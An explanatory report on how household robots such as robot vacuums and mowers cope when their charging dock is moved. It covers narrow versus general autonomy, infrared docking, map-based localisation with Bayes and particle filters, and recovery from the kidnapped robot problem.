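# How Well Autonomous Robots Cope with Changes in Their Environment, and the Gap between Narrow and General Autonomy

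## What it means for a robot to be autonomous

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and acts in them without a person steering it. The most familiar example is the robot vacuum cleaner, which leaves its charging dock, cleans the floors and drives back to recharge. It can do this for months without help and then fail because its owner has moved the dock across the room. In *S6max lost after moving dock/base*, the owner binbinhfr describes a Roborock vacuum that worked well on two floors until the dock was moved. It then drove to the old spot, searched a little way around it and never reached the new one. A Wyze owner in the forum thread *Robot vacuum* saw the same behaviour, so they set the robot down in front of the dock and closed the door on the old location. The robot drove around for a few minutes and stopped, then mapped the room again and docked. Its wheels and sensors had been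 good enough all along, so its earlier failure to find the dock needs another explanation.

### Basic terms

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's work as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. Software uses measurements from sensors such as cameras, laser scanners and wheel counters to estimate where the robot is and what surrounds it, then picks the next action. The motors carry out that action, the movement changes what the sensors pick up, and the cycle begins again. Parts of the cycle run at different speeds. In the textbook's example of a drone, the map updates about twice a second, while the flight controller makes corrections about 200 times a second. The cycle allows a robot to adjust to surprises, but only to the extent that new measurements can overwrite what the software has stored.

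A robot's pose is its position and the direction it faces. The simplest way to track it is odometry, which estimates movement from wheel turns and motion sensors. Errors in these estimates add up. A heading that is wrong by one degree puts the robot about 17 centimetres off its line after ten metres, and the robot can't detect this from its wheel counts. Robots therefore also keep a map of walls, furniture and often the dock, and work out their pose by comparing it with what their sensors pick up, which is called localisation. Some robots also use the dock as a starting point. iRobot's *Where to Place the Dock* advises against moving the dock to another floor because the robot uses it as a reference when it begins a job. Most designs that rely on a map make the static-world assumption, which is that everything on the map stays where the robot mapped it.

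A robot's policy is the rule that turns what it senses into what it does. Programmers may write it by hand, or a neural network may learn it from examples. Either way, somebody prepared it for certain conditions, and distribution shift is the difference between those conditions and the ones the robot meets in use. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), even minor changes that seem indistinguishable can take a learned policy outside the range its training data reliably covers. A robot that works from a map also faces distribution shift when its dock is moved.

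### Narrow and general autonomy

Some textbooks define autonomy as acting without human intervention. *Agents Situated in Environments*, for example, distinguishes autonomous agents from semi-autonomous ones, which have a human in the loop. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007) uses a washing machine to explain why this definition is too broad, since the machine can run through a cycle without human intervention. The framework's working group, drawn from American government laboratories and contractors, rated unmanned vehicles on three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity, and independence from human operators. The group first used the term "levels of autonomy" but later adopted "contextual autonomous capability", because a level means little unless the mission and environment are known. It considered averaging the three scores into a single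 number but judged that the result would probably be too crude to be informative.

Three scales, similar to NIST's, distinguish narrow from general autonomy. The first is the range of tasks a robot can do, whereas NIST looked more at how hard each mission is. The second is the range of environments in which the robot can do those tasks. The third is its ability to recover without a person when something goes wrong, and any human action needed to get it working again counts as an intervention. Narrow autonomy is doing a fixed task without human help, under the conditions the robot was designed or trained for. General autonomy is doing many tasks without human help, in places and conditions that nobody prepared the robot for.

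The vacuum cleaner sits near the bottom of the task scale but does better on environments, since the same model works in very different homes once it has mapped them. When the charging station is moved, makers differ in how much of the recovery they leave to the owner. Ecovacs' *If the robot cannot return to the station* tells owners to put the station back in its original position. If the station has vanished from the map, the robot falls back on "exploratory charging", which the company says has a low success rate. Neato Robotics' *‘No Go’ lines* tells owners to create a new floor plan and redraw the boundaries on it if the base moves more than two feet. Dyson's *My robot is not docking correctly* also recommends re-mapping. But when JessRV30 (2025), in *Moving charging station*, asked on TP-Link's forum whether moving the base meant mapping the whole house again, the accepted answer was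 that the owner could start the robot docking at the new place and the map would update itself. Roborock's support staff suggested a similar fix to binbinhfr, with deleting the map as the fallback.

Humanoid robots can show nearly the reverse profile. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, sends humanoids, usually two per visit, to do several chores in different homes for $30 an hour. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) relays a local television report that a person operates each robot from a central location, deciding when to let it work alone and when to take over. The company's chief executive, Alex Koch, said that present AI cannot fully control a humanoid by itself. The service therefore scores well on the range of tasks and homes but poorly on independence, and much of that range depends on the operators. Even the range is in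 dispute, as Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, doubted that the machines could do anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house.

Other humanoids now work in unfamiliar rooms without an operator. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected a general-purpose vision-language model, which takes images and text, to a humanoid with a small library of skills: walking to a place, picking things up and opening drawers. In an unfamiliar kitchen, and without training specific to it, the robot gathered coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view when it started. When an action fails, the model receives the outcome and can choose a different next step. This is a real advance on the recovery scale, but two demonstrated tasks in one kitchen are weak evidence of how often it works. Adcock (2026), the chief executive of the robot maker Figure,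 posted four hours of video of a humanoid working in 30 rented homes without new training, an average of about eight minutes per home. The field now prizes this kind of breadth. *π0.5* (Physical Intelligence, 2025), an American startup's announcement of a robot-control model, describes doing even a simple task in a new setting as a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity.

"Narrow" and "general" are too blunt as a pair of categories. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized an earlier scheme for treating generality as something an AI system either has or lacks, and proposed five levels based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) gives five levels for robots, from machines built for a single task to all-purpose ones that need no human intervention. The two words are best taken as names for the far ends of such scales.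 However, a single scale works only if breadth and independence rise together, and a teleoperated cleaner that does many chores has no clear place on it.

### Built-in knowledge, the beetle and the wasp

The scales describe what a robot can do, while an older account defines autonomy by where the robot's behaviour comes from. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) note that "autonomous" has come to mean roughly "not under the immediate control of a human" and say they want a stronger sense. They imagine a clock whose manufacturer knew that its owner would fly to Australia and built in a mechanism to shift the hands at the right moment. The clock would show the correct time, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the designer. A later edition of the chapter defines an agent as lacking autonomy to the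 extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts, which are what its sensors deliver at a given moment.

Russell and Norvig's textbook formally defines a policy as a function from everything sensed so far to an action, a = f(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ). Their example is a toy vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which senses only which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. If the square is dirty, it cleans it; otherwise it moves to the other square. If the layout is known, clean squares stay clean, and the score is one point per clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, no other policy has a higher expected score. If each move loses a point, the same policy does badly because it keeps moving back and forth after both squares are clean. If the layout is unknown, it fails because it doesn't explore. The policy is good only given facts about its world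 that the designer settled beforehand.

An agent with no prior knowledge and no experience would have to act at random, so Russell and Norvig recommend giving it some initial knowledge as well as the ability to learn. Their definition of autonomy is harder to apply than it looks. The household vacuum made its map from its own percepts, which should count towards its autonomy, but once the map is finished, the software may treat the dock's position as fixed, as if it had been programmed at the factory. Similarly, a neural network that stops learning when it leaves the laboratory got its knowledge from data, but in the customer's kitchen that knowledge is as fixed as a programmer's rule. In both cases, autonomy depends on whether the robot can still use new measurements to correct earlier ones.

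To show what happens when they cannot, the textbook uses insects as examples. A dung beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the way back, the beetle continues and makes the motions of plugging the nest without it. The later edition adds the Sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes inside to check it, and comes out to pull the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again. According to the textbook, she repeats this dozens of times, unable to learn that her plan is failing.

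The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the history of the wasp anecdote in *The Sphex story* (2013) and found it much weaker than its reputation. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times and she had never changed her routine. A few lines later, he reported that wasps in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. In America, George and Elizabeth Peckham found that their wasp stopped making the extra visit after a few removals. A popular biology book of 1931 printed both results in one paragraph. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, who seems to have taken the story from that book, repeated only the first in 1963, and Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett then spread his version through cognitive science for decades.

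Jane Brockmann's 1985 test is the most careful one that Keijzer describes. Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 positions around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten stopped repeating it and took the prey in, five stopped searching, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition is real and not rare, but the claim that the wasp cannot do otherwise is false for many wasps. There are also sensible reasons for the habit. Walter Teschner observed in 1959 that some digger wasps use the trip inside to turn round, and Brockmann thought the repeated visits were a useful response to prey that can jam in the nest.

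An agent that works from built-in assumptions succeeds only where those assumptions are true. Russell and Norvig made this point in their 1995 textbook with the beetle alone, and the hypothetical two-square vacuum cleaner shows it without either the beetle or the wasp. But one striking failure does not show that an agent is totally rigid. A routine that looks stupid when an experimenter interferes may work well in the conditions in which it normally runs. For example, driving back to where the dock was last time is a good routine in homes where the dock is not moved.

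### Kinds of evidence

A forum post about one lost vacuum is about as strong as the evidence from Fabre's first colony. It proves that the failure can happen, but not how common it is or whether another model would fail in the same way. Manuals, patents and support pages are better evidence of what the makers assumed, because a company that tells owners to put the dock back is revealing that its robot depends on the dock's position. These sources seldom give rates. Ecovacs, for example, says that exploratory charging has a low success rate but gives no figure. Theory can prove what must happen for every robot that meets certain assumptions, but someone still has to check whether those assumptions hold in a given living room.

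Experiments can isolate causes. A researcher makes one deliberate change to the test conditions, called a perturbation, and compares the robot's success rate (the share of attempts in which it completes the task) before and after. A fall from 90% to 40% under altered lighting would measure sensitivity to lighting, but it would not show how often the light changes in a real home, because the researcher chose the change. Learning that requires observing robots in service over weeks or months and counting the interventions. Long observation also catches failures that no one thought to test for, but these usually have several causes at once, and there is usually no second robot in unchanged conditions for comparison.

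## How household robots navigate and find their docks

Around 1950 the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built small wheeled machines he called tortoises. They steered towards light and returned to a lit hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. They had no map, so they could still have found the hutch if someone had moved it, provided its lamp stayed in view.

### Docking by infrared light

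iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba vacuum, applied the same principle with infrared light. It first applied for a patent on the method in January 2004, and Cohen, Ozick and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous robot auto-docking and energy management systems and methods*, set it out in a later patent of the same family. Their goal was a robot that an owner could set up once and never have to help again. Wires on or under the floor could guide a robot home, but somebody would have to move the wires along with the dock. The inventors preferred a dock that sends out its own signals, so that the robot could connect to it "regardless of location of the base station".

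The robot first checks its battery by measuring the current flowing in and out, measuring the voltage, or counting running time, and sorts the result into three levels. At the high level, it vacuums and keeps away from the dock, because a collision could push the dock to a spot where docking is impossible. To keep the robot away, the dock emits an infrared signal in a full circle from its top. When the robot detects the signal, it turns until the signal disappears, turns a little further (20 degrees in one version), and continues cleaning.

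At the medium level, the robot cleans as before but stops avoiding the dock. If it comes across one of the dock's signals, it follows the signal to the dock, which Cohen and colleagues call passive seeking. At the low level, the robot searches actively. It can switch off the vacuum to save energy and replace movements such as spirals, which do little to bring it closer to the dock, with more deliberate ones such as following walls.

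Two more infrared beams point out from the front of the dock, one on the left and one on the right from the point of view of a robot facing it. Each carries a different code, a pattern of pulses that the robot's detector can recognise even when both beams reach it at once. If the robot detects only the left beam, it moves right, and if it detects only the right beam, it moves left. When it detects both, it is in the overlap directly in front of the dock, and it drives straight ahead at a lower speed. If it drifts out of the overlap, it steers back by the same rule.

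A narrow overlap gives better alignment but is harder to find. *Autonomous Coverage Robot Navigation System* (Ozick, Okerholm and colleagues, 2009) describes a later iRobot design in which each beam is about 20 to 30 degrees wide and the two overlap by about six to ten degrees. If an overlap of eight degrees spreads from a single point, it is about 14 centimetres wide a metre from the dock and narrows towards the dock.

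The robot stops when its charging contacts touch those on the dock. Until then, the dock's contacts carry only five volts and at most a thousandth of an ampere, which is harmless to people and pets. The robot's contacts have a precise electrical resistance that lowers this voltage to a known value. When the dock's microprocessor detects that value, it turns on the charging current, up to about 1.25 amperes at 22 volts. It repeats the check at least once a minute, so charging stops if something knocks the robot off the dock. After charging, the robot resumes its task. It can leave with only a partial charge if it has tracked its route and has little of the floor left to cover.

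Once the robot is within range of the beams, it doesn't need a map to dock. The procedure still works if the owner moves the dock, because the beams move with it. The search beforehand is the weak part, since Cohen and colleagues concede that finding the dock by chance in a large room could take far too long. They suggest using longer beams or having the robot retrace its route since it last touched the dock. They report no trials, and so no success rate.

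Walls are also a problem for any beacon. *Recharge docking system for mobile robot*, a 1980s patent for a security robot, points out that a robot can home in on a beacon only if the beacon is in its line of sight when it needs to charge. The patent's robot therefore carried a map of points along its patrol and planned the shortest path back to the dock from wherever it was. This method can get a robot back from another room, but only if the dock has not moved.

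### What each generation stores

iRobot went the same way in stages. Its oldest models still in the company's comparison, iRobot's *How does my Robot Navigate?*, bump into things and turn. Later ones use cameras or floor sensors, and the current ones use LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. The table sets out what the software keeps and how the robot gets back.

| Roomba models | How they find their way | What they store | How they return to the dock |
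|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 800 and e Series | Drive until they meet an obstacle, then turn | Obstacles met during the clean | Go to the starting point and look for the infrared signal |
| i3 and i5 | Floor sensors, with straight walls as landmarks | A map that iRobot calls temporary | Go to the dock's general area and look for the infrared signal |
| Essentials | Gyroscopes and an optical wheel sensor, with straight walls as landmarks | Wall segments visited during the clean | Follow the wall and look for the infrared signal |
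| 900 Series | Camera landmarks | A map for one clean, which the robot does not use again | Go to the starting point, or to a dock found on the way |
| s9, i6 to i8 and j Series | Camera landmarks | Saved maps that include the dock | Go to the dock's place on the map |
| Mini and 100 to 700 Series | LiDAR, with a camera on some models | Three to five saved maps | Use LiDAR to locate the dock |

After 60 to 90 minutes, the bump-and-turn models return to where they started. A robot started in the middle of a room returns there even if there is no dock nearby, and it doesn't dock unless it detects an infrared signal. This method copes well with an owner who moves the dock between cleans, because the robot returns to the dock's new position as long as it starts from there. The 900 Series has the same advantage because it discards its map after each clean. For both, the static-world assumption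 only has to hold for a single clean. Moving the dock during a clean breaks that assumption, and Dyson warns owners of its own robot never to do it.

The i3 and i5 start by backing off the dock, turning round and looking for a good straight wall. They use the wall to correct their odometry, and if they lose track of their pose, they return to the dock or look for another stretch of wall they visited earlier. They have no camera, so they can work in the dark. It is unclear whether they keep their map after a clean. The comparison describes the map as temporary, but iRobot's *Guide to Imprint™ Smart Maps* lists them as having one saved map, which the owner has to delete and replace to change anything on it. iRobot added a saved map to some of its i1 robots through a software upgrade, so the comparison may be out of date for the i3 and i5. According to the guide, these robots must start from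 the dock, and owners must not move them during a clean.

The Roomba Essentials uses walls to locate itself in much the same way, but it also relies on them to return to its dock. iRobot warns that the robot "will never find the dock" if the dock is not on an exterior wall. The likely reason is that the robot follows the outer wall around the edge of the home and may not pass close enough to a dock on an interior wall to detect its signal. The designers assumed that the dock would be on an exterior wall, and the robot cannot learn otherwise. An owner who moved the dock only a few metres, to the other side of a room, could lose automatic recharging for good.

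Robots with cameras recognise landmarks such as picture frames, windows, ceiling fans and lights, and most of these robots need the room to be lit. From the s9, i7 and j Series onwards, iRobot's software saves the map, adds new landmarks over time and drops those the robot no longer uses. Owners can then send the robot to a specific room or draw zones that it must not enter. When the battery runs low, the robot goes directly to the dock's stored position, recharges for two to three hours and returns to where it stopped. These features save time, but they extend the static-world assumption from one clean to every clean that uses the map.

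LiDAR models measure the shape of the room directly. According to iRobot's *Guide to ClearView™ LiDAR Maps*, these robots change their routes in real time if obstacles have moved since the last clean. The 200 Series, whose built-in sensor iRobot calls a half-LiDAR, turns full circle a couple of times at the start to work out its position and orientation and build a complete map. Owners may move the dock, but iRobot advises against doing so often because the robot still uses it as a reference point.

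### The dock as goal and as origin

Moving the dock can cause two failures, and makers' advice seldom separates them. The simpler one is that the robot returns to where the dock used to be. Wyze's *Do I have to reset the map if I move the charging station?* explains that its vacuum starts and ends each clean at the dock, whose location the software saves to the map. If the owner moves the dock before or during a clean, the vacuum tries to return to the original location. This can happen even if the vacuum's estimate of its own position and orientation is perfect. Whether it recovers depends on whether it can detect the dock from there, or how far it searches.

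The other failure concerns the dock's role as the origin of the map, the point (0, 0) from which the software measures everything else. A robot that starts on its dock starts at a known position. Neato Robotics describes the dock as the home location from which its robots determine their place on the floor plan and the positions of their no-go lines. The dock can also serve as a reference for direction. iRobot's *Tips on Where and How you should place your Roomba® Home Base®* warns that a dock standing at an angle to the wall makes the robot clean diagonally. Roborock's *What should I do when the map is in a wrong angle?* gives the placement of the dock as a possible cause of a crooked map. For robot lawn mowers, Sunseeker's *Can the base station or charging station be moved after the map is created?* says that owners must rebuild the map after any movement of the dock, or it "may be totally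 wrong".

The error can be large. Suppose the dock is at (0, 0) on the map, in metres, and the robot leaves it facing along the x-axis. The owner then moves the dock 3 metres along the x-axis and turns it 90 degrees to the left. The robot now starts at (3, 0), facing along the y-axis, but its software still uses (0, 0) and the old direction. If the owner sends it to (5, 0), it drives 5 metres straight ahead and its software records that it has arrived, but it is actually at (3, 5). It is off by 2 metres along the x-axis and 5 metres along the y-axis, so it has missed the target by √(2² + 5²) = √29, or about 5.4 metres.

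In general, a robot with this wrong starting pose that tries to reach (x, y) ends up at (3 − y, x). The error therefore varies from place to place. A robot sent to (5, 5) ends up 7 metres away, at (−2, 5), while one sent to (1.5, 1.5) reaches exactly the right spot, although it faces the wrong way. An owner who happened to test the robot near that spot might conclude that it had coped with the move. (The example ignores walls and furniture, which would stop the robot or force a detour in most homes.)

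The same error can bring the robot back to its dock. When the job is done, the software plans a path to (0, 0), but the error carries the robot to (3, 0), where the dock now stands. A robot with a completely wrong pose could therefore clean the wrong room, cross its no-go lines and still dock without trouble. If it corrects its pose during the clean by comparing its camera or LiDAR measurements with the map, it will clean the right room but then drive to the dock's old position. The software uses the dock as both the origin for its pose and the goal of its return trip, so after the dock moves, the robot needs both a correct pose and a corrected dock position.

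That may be why so many makers tell owners to start a new map. A new map corrects both errors at once, so the company doesn't have to work out which one the owner has run into. But the owner may have to name the rooms and draw the zones again. One Wyze owner in the forum thread *Robot vacuum* complained of losing room names and cleaning schedules.

### How far a dock may move

Makers disagree about how much a dock can move before it matters. Neato's limit is two feet (about 60 centimetres). Vorwerk, a German appliance company, recommends making a new floor plan every time the dock moves, but says the robot will usually find its way back if a chair or someone's foot has pushed the dock a few centimetres, though it may take much longer than usual. If the dock ends up close to a no-go line, the owner has to redraw both the floor plan and the lines.

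Infrared docking may be one reason why small shifts in the dock's position do little harm. Cohen and colleagues describe beams that reach from about 15 centimetres to several feet beyond the dock, so a robot that drives to the old place can still pick them up. However, neither Neato nor Vorwerk publishes the tests behind its figure, and they may have chosen different safety margins. A robot might often cope if the dock is moved one metre, even though its maker promises only 60 centimetres.

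Both companies also give their limits as distances, although turning the dock can cause a larger error than moving it. Moving the dock 60 centimetres without turning it shifts every destination by 60 centimetres. If the dock turns on the spot by an angle θ, a destination at distance d shifts by 2d sin(θ/2). At five metres, a seven-degree turn produces an error of about 61 centimetres, roughly Neato's allowance. A person could easily turn a dock that far while cleaning behind it. A robot can remove this error by correcting its position and heading against the walls, but not if it relies on the dock for its heading.

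Other companies don't allow for any movement of the dock after mapping. Ecovacs lets owners move the dock freely before the robot has made its map but requires a new map if they move it afterwards (*Can the docking station be relocated after it has been installed?*, updated in July 2025). In *When Should You Remap Your Robot Vacuum?*, Narwal says the robot updates its map during ordinary cleaning if someone moves a side table, but recommends mapping again if someone moves the dock, as it does after moving sofas or removing walls. This can be explained by the dock's role as the robot's goal and perhaps as the origin of its map, but not by its size, since it is smaller than many side tables.

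The space around the dock's new location also matters. iRobot asks for about half a metre of free space on each side of the dock and 1.2 metres in front, while Roborock's *What should I do when the robot cleaner cannot find its dock?* gives half a metre and 1.5 metres. Roborock lists several causes of failure, including an obstacle in the way, starting the robot away from the dock, and carrying it by hand. Its remedies include wiping the dock's signal area and the robot's front sensor. An owner who moves the dock into a tight corner may therefore blame the map for a failure caused by a blocked or dirty sensor.

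### Robots that update the dock's position

Some recent models can accept a new dock position without a new map. JessRV30, who was advised on TP-Link's forum to dock a Tapo vacuum in the new place, replied that it now worked perfectly. Another owner in the thread had moved the dock to a different room, set the robot down about half a metre in front of it and pressed the return button, after which the map updated. In the Wyze thread, a second owner moved the dock and started a full clean from there. The robot, running a test version of its software, docked in the new place and saved the position, although Wyze's official advice is to reset the map. Owners of a eufy vacuum disagree about whether a reset is needed in the thread *Hiyaaaa, I star*. Two recommend one, while a third says that putting the robot back on the moved dock by hand is enough.

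Makers of robot lawn mowers have built the procedure for a relocated dock into their apps. The owner of a Roborock mower drives it by remote control or carries it to the new dock, starts it charging and presses a button to update the location. eufy's *How do I reconnect the Robot Lawn Mower base station after relocating it?*, from November 2025, describes an option that sends the mower out to work out its position and then back to the dock. Segway's Navimow X3 can detect that someone has moved its dock or the antenna it uses for positioning. In *Navimow X3 What should I do if the App says the charging station or antenna was moved*, the company tells owners to use a relocation function if they have moved the dock, and to make a new map if they have also moved the antenna.

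These procedures probably work because the charging current shows that the robot is at the dock and its other sensors show where it is on the map, which together give the dock's new position. The robot must be able to find its pose without relying on the dock, otherwise it would only confirm the old position. Most of the procedures also need a person to carry the robot, drive it or tell the app what has happened, and each of those counts as an intervention. The Wyze vacuum on test software needed the least help, but its owner still had to start it from the new place.

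Updating the dock's position automatically can also go wrong. Grant1234 (2025), in *Docking station moving on map*, reports that "every month or 2" the dock on a TP-Link vacuum's map moved "for no reason", and the robot could not find the real one. Redjacket (2025), in *Charging Station Change Place*, reports that the dock jumped to a random place on the map almost every time the robot cleaned a selection of rooms, and more often when the map was locked against changes. Domotique69 (2024), in *Tapo rv30 Max Plus base mooves on it’s own*, reports that the dock returned to the right place on the map after another clean.

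A wrong pose would explain these cases. If the robot's position estimate is two metres off when it touches the dock, the software will record the dock two metres from its true position. TP-Link's staff asked Grant1234 whether anyone had moved the robot by hand, and Roborock's *Docking Station Repositioning* advises against doing so during a clean because it can confuse the robot. But the owners' posts don't establish the cause, and Redjacket's trouble with the locked map suggests it could be a software fault instead. A robot has to update the dock's recorded position to cope when someone moves the dock, but if it does so too readily, it can lose a dock that nobody has touched.

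How often either failure happens is unknown. Owners tend to post when something breaks, and nobody counts the robots that found a moved dock on the first try. Only two of these owners give even a rough frequency, both for a dock that moved on the map by itself. Redjacket's moved on almost every clean of selected rooms, and Grant1234's moved every month or two. If Grant1234's robot docked once a day, that would mean one error in roughly 30 to 60 dockings, though only for one robot in one home. To estimate a rate, a maker would have to record how many times owners moved their docks, how far, and how many of those robots got back without help. Makers whose robots report to an app may already have much of this information, but they publish none of it on their support pages.

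## How a robot estimates where it is, and how it gets lost

If an owner moves a dock with the vacuum still on it, the robot may start its next clean with a wrong pose. Whether it recovers depends on how its software weighs new measurements against its existing estimate. The standard methods do this by giving every possible pose on the map a probability, rather than storing a single pose. Roboticists call this set of probabilities the robot's belief.

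### Predicting and correcting

Thrun, Burgard and Fox (2005), in *Probabilistic Robotics*, build all their algorithms on the Bayes filter, which updates the belief in two steps. The first step predicts where the robot is now from how it has moved:

bel⁻(xₜ) = Σ p(xₜ | uₜ, xₜ₋₁) · bel(xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the pose at time t, uₜ is the movement since the last update, usually from odometry, and the sum runs over every pose xₜ₋₁ the robot could have had before. For poses that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. To get the probability that the robot is now at the kitchen door, the software takes each earlier pose, multiplies its probability by the chance that the movement led from there to the door, and adds up the results. Wheels slip, so this step spreads the belief over more poses. In one of the textbook's examples, the heading from a robot's odometry was off by about 50 degrees after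 40 metres.

The second step corrects the prediction with a sensor reading:

bel(xₜ) = η · p(zₜ | xₜ, m) · bel⁻(xₜ)

The sensor model p(zₜ | xₜ, m) gives the probability of the reading zₜ if the robot were at pose xₜ on the map m. Poses that make the reading likely gain probability, and the others lose it. The factor η rescales the results so that they add up to one.

The filter also needs an initial belief. If the robot could be anywhere, every pose gets the same probability. If it starts at a known place, such as the charging station in Gammelli and colleagues' example, nearly all the probability lies in a small area around that place.

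### Why a confident mistake is hard to correct

Suppose a corridor has four cells, with doors at cells 1 and 3. The robot's door sensor is right 90% of the time. The robot's belief is 97% for cell 1 and 1% for each of the other cells. Someone then carries the robot to cell 2. Its odometry doesn't register the move, and the sensor reads "no door" three times.

After the first reading, the software multiplies the probabilities of cells 1 and 3 by 0.1, because a robot beside a door would get this reading only 10% of the time. It multiplies those of cells 2 and 4 by 0.9. The results are 0.097, 0.009, 0.001 and 0.009, which add up to 0.116. The software then divides each result by 0.116 so that they add up to one, which leaves cell 1 with 0.836. It processes the next two readings in the same way.

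| "No door" readings so far | Cell 1 (door) | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (door) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.970 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| One | 0.836 | 0.078 | 0.009 | 0.078 |
| Two | 0.373 | 0.312 | 0.004 | 0.312 |
| Three | 0.062 | 0.469 | 0.001 | 0.469 |

Cell 1 is still the most probable place after two readings that contradict it. The third reading puts cells 2 and 4 well ahead, but they stay tied because neither has a door. More readings from the same spot can't show which of the two the robot is in.

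If the belief had started at 25% for every cell, a single "no door" reading would have cut cell 1 to 5%, which is lower than it is after three readings here. Each reading multiplies the ratio of cell 2's probability to cell 1's by nine, whatever the starting belief, so the more confident the robot is in a wrong position, the more readings it needs to correct the mistake. If cell 2 had started at one in a million, it would have needed seven readings to overtake cell 1. If the other cells had started at exactly zero, the robot could never have recovered, because multiplying zero by 0.9 gives zero.

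### The static-world assumption in the sensor model

The same three "no door" readings could also occur if nobody had moved the robot from cell 1 but someone had hung a curtain over the door there. The arithmetic would be identical, so the probability of cell 1 would fall to 0.062 even though the robot was still there.

The calculation assumes a static world in two ways. Through m, the sensor model treats a door on the map as a door in the corridor. The filter also treats every reading as independent evidence. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (2011) formally state this assumption in *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* as the condition that, given the robot's pose, earlier readings provide no further information about later ones. This is reasonable for random sensor errors, but a curtain causes the same error in every reading. If the sensor's errors always persisted like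 this, three readings would provide no more information than one, and the probability of cell 1 should have stayed at 0.836.

Sensor models can allow for some obstacles that aren't on the map. For distance sensors, Fox and colleagues combine a bell curve around the distance to the nearest mapped obstacle with a separate probability that something unmapped is in the way. They fitted this model to eleven million pairs of expected and measured distances. It copes with an occasional passer-by or closed door, but it allows for obstructions only on average and isn't sufficient when obstructions corrupt more than half of the readings. Rhino and Minerva, two robots that guided visitors around museums in the late 1990s, constantly faced crowds large enough to cause this problem. Thrun and colleagues explain that if visitors line up so that the sensor readings resemble those from a wall, every new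 reading raises the robot's estimate of the probability that it is next to a real wall.

One solution is to discard suspect readings before they reach the Bayes filter. Fox and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The entropy filter keeps only the readings that confirm the robot's current belief about its position. The distance filter drops any reading that has a more than 99% probability of being shorter than the map predicts, because a person in front of a wall shortens the measured distance. In museum crowds, the robot lost track of its position 26.8% of the time without filtering and less than 2% of the time with it.

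Both rules can discard the wrong evidence. If the belief is wrong, the entropy filter throws away the readings that would correct it. The distance filter is safer because it keeps surprisingly long readings, which lets a lost robot recover. But its designers had people in mind, not furniture. If someone removes a wardrobe that is on the map, the readings get longer, so the filter accepts them all and they lower the probability the robot assigns to its true pose.

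### Monte Carlo localisation

A real robot has far more possible poses than a robot in a four-cell corridor. Fox and colleagues divided an area of 30 by 30 metres into 15-centimetre squares, with headings in steps of two degrees, which gave 7.2 million poses. Computers of the time could not update them all at every step, so Fox's team updated only the more probable ones.

Monte Carlo localisation represents the belief with a sample of poses, called particles. The probability is high where many particles lie close together. At each update, the software moves every particle by the distance and angle measured by odometry, plus a random error. It then uses the sensor model to weight each particle by how well the latest reading fits that pose. Finally, it draws a new set of particles from the old one, picking each with probability proportional to its weight, so particles with high weights tend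 to be copied several times and those with low weights tend to disappear.

Thrun and colleagues show this with a robot in a 54-by-18-metre office, using 100,000 particles. After the robot had driven five metres, the particles still covered much of the floor. They later gathered around four places, and after about 55 metres only the correct one was left. Tracking a robot whose pose is already known takes much less computing. In another of their examples, a version that adjusts its particle count used under 1% of the initial number once it had found the robot.

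Saving computation in this way makes recovery harder. The exact Bayes filter gives an unlikely pose a tiny probability, but a sample of particles may leave that pose out entirely. Suppose the corridor robot has 100 particles, 97 in cell 1 and one in each of the other cells. The robot is in cell 1 and correctly reads "door". The lone particle in cell 2 now has a weight of 0.1 out of a total of 88.4, so there is about an 89% chance that none of the 100 new draws picks it. A single correct reading will therefore probably leave cell 2 with no particles, and if someone then carries the robot there, the filter will have no particle in that cell to copy.

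Thrun and colleagues point out that Monte Carlo localisation would fail with a sensor that always gave the exact pose, because no randomly moved particle would match it precisely. The simple fix is to use a sensor model that assumes more noise than the sensor has.

### Recovering a kidnapped robot

In the kidnapped robot problem, someone moves a robot without its software registering the move, and the robot must recover from a confident but wrong estimate of its pose. This is harder than starting with no information, because the software must first reject an estimate that looks good. People rarely move working robots this way, but Thrun and colleagues argue that the problem matters because most of the leading localisation methods cannot be guaranteed never to fail. Moving a robot on purpose tests whether it can recover from such failures.

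The standard remedy is to keep adding particles at random poses all over the map. The difficulty is deciding how many. The textbook's method first computes how well the latest reading fits the particles on average, w_avg, and then updates two running averages of it:

w_slow ← w_slow + α_slow · (w_avg − w_slow)

w_fast ← w_fast + α_fast · (w_avg − w_fast)

The rate α_fast is much larger than α_slow, so w_fast follows the last few readings while w_slow reflects a longer history. When the software draws the new set of particles, it replaces each draw with a random pose with probability

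max(0, 1 − w_fast / w_slow)

If recent readings fit as well as usual or better, the probability of placing a new particle at random is zero. If w_fast has fallen to 0.10 while w_slow is still 0.50, the probability is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.8, so the robot places about 800 of every 1,000 new particles at random.

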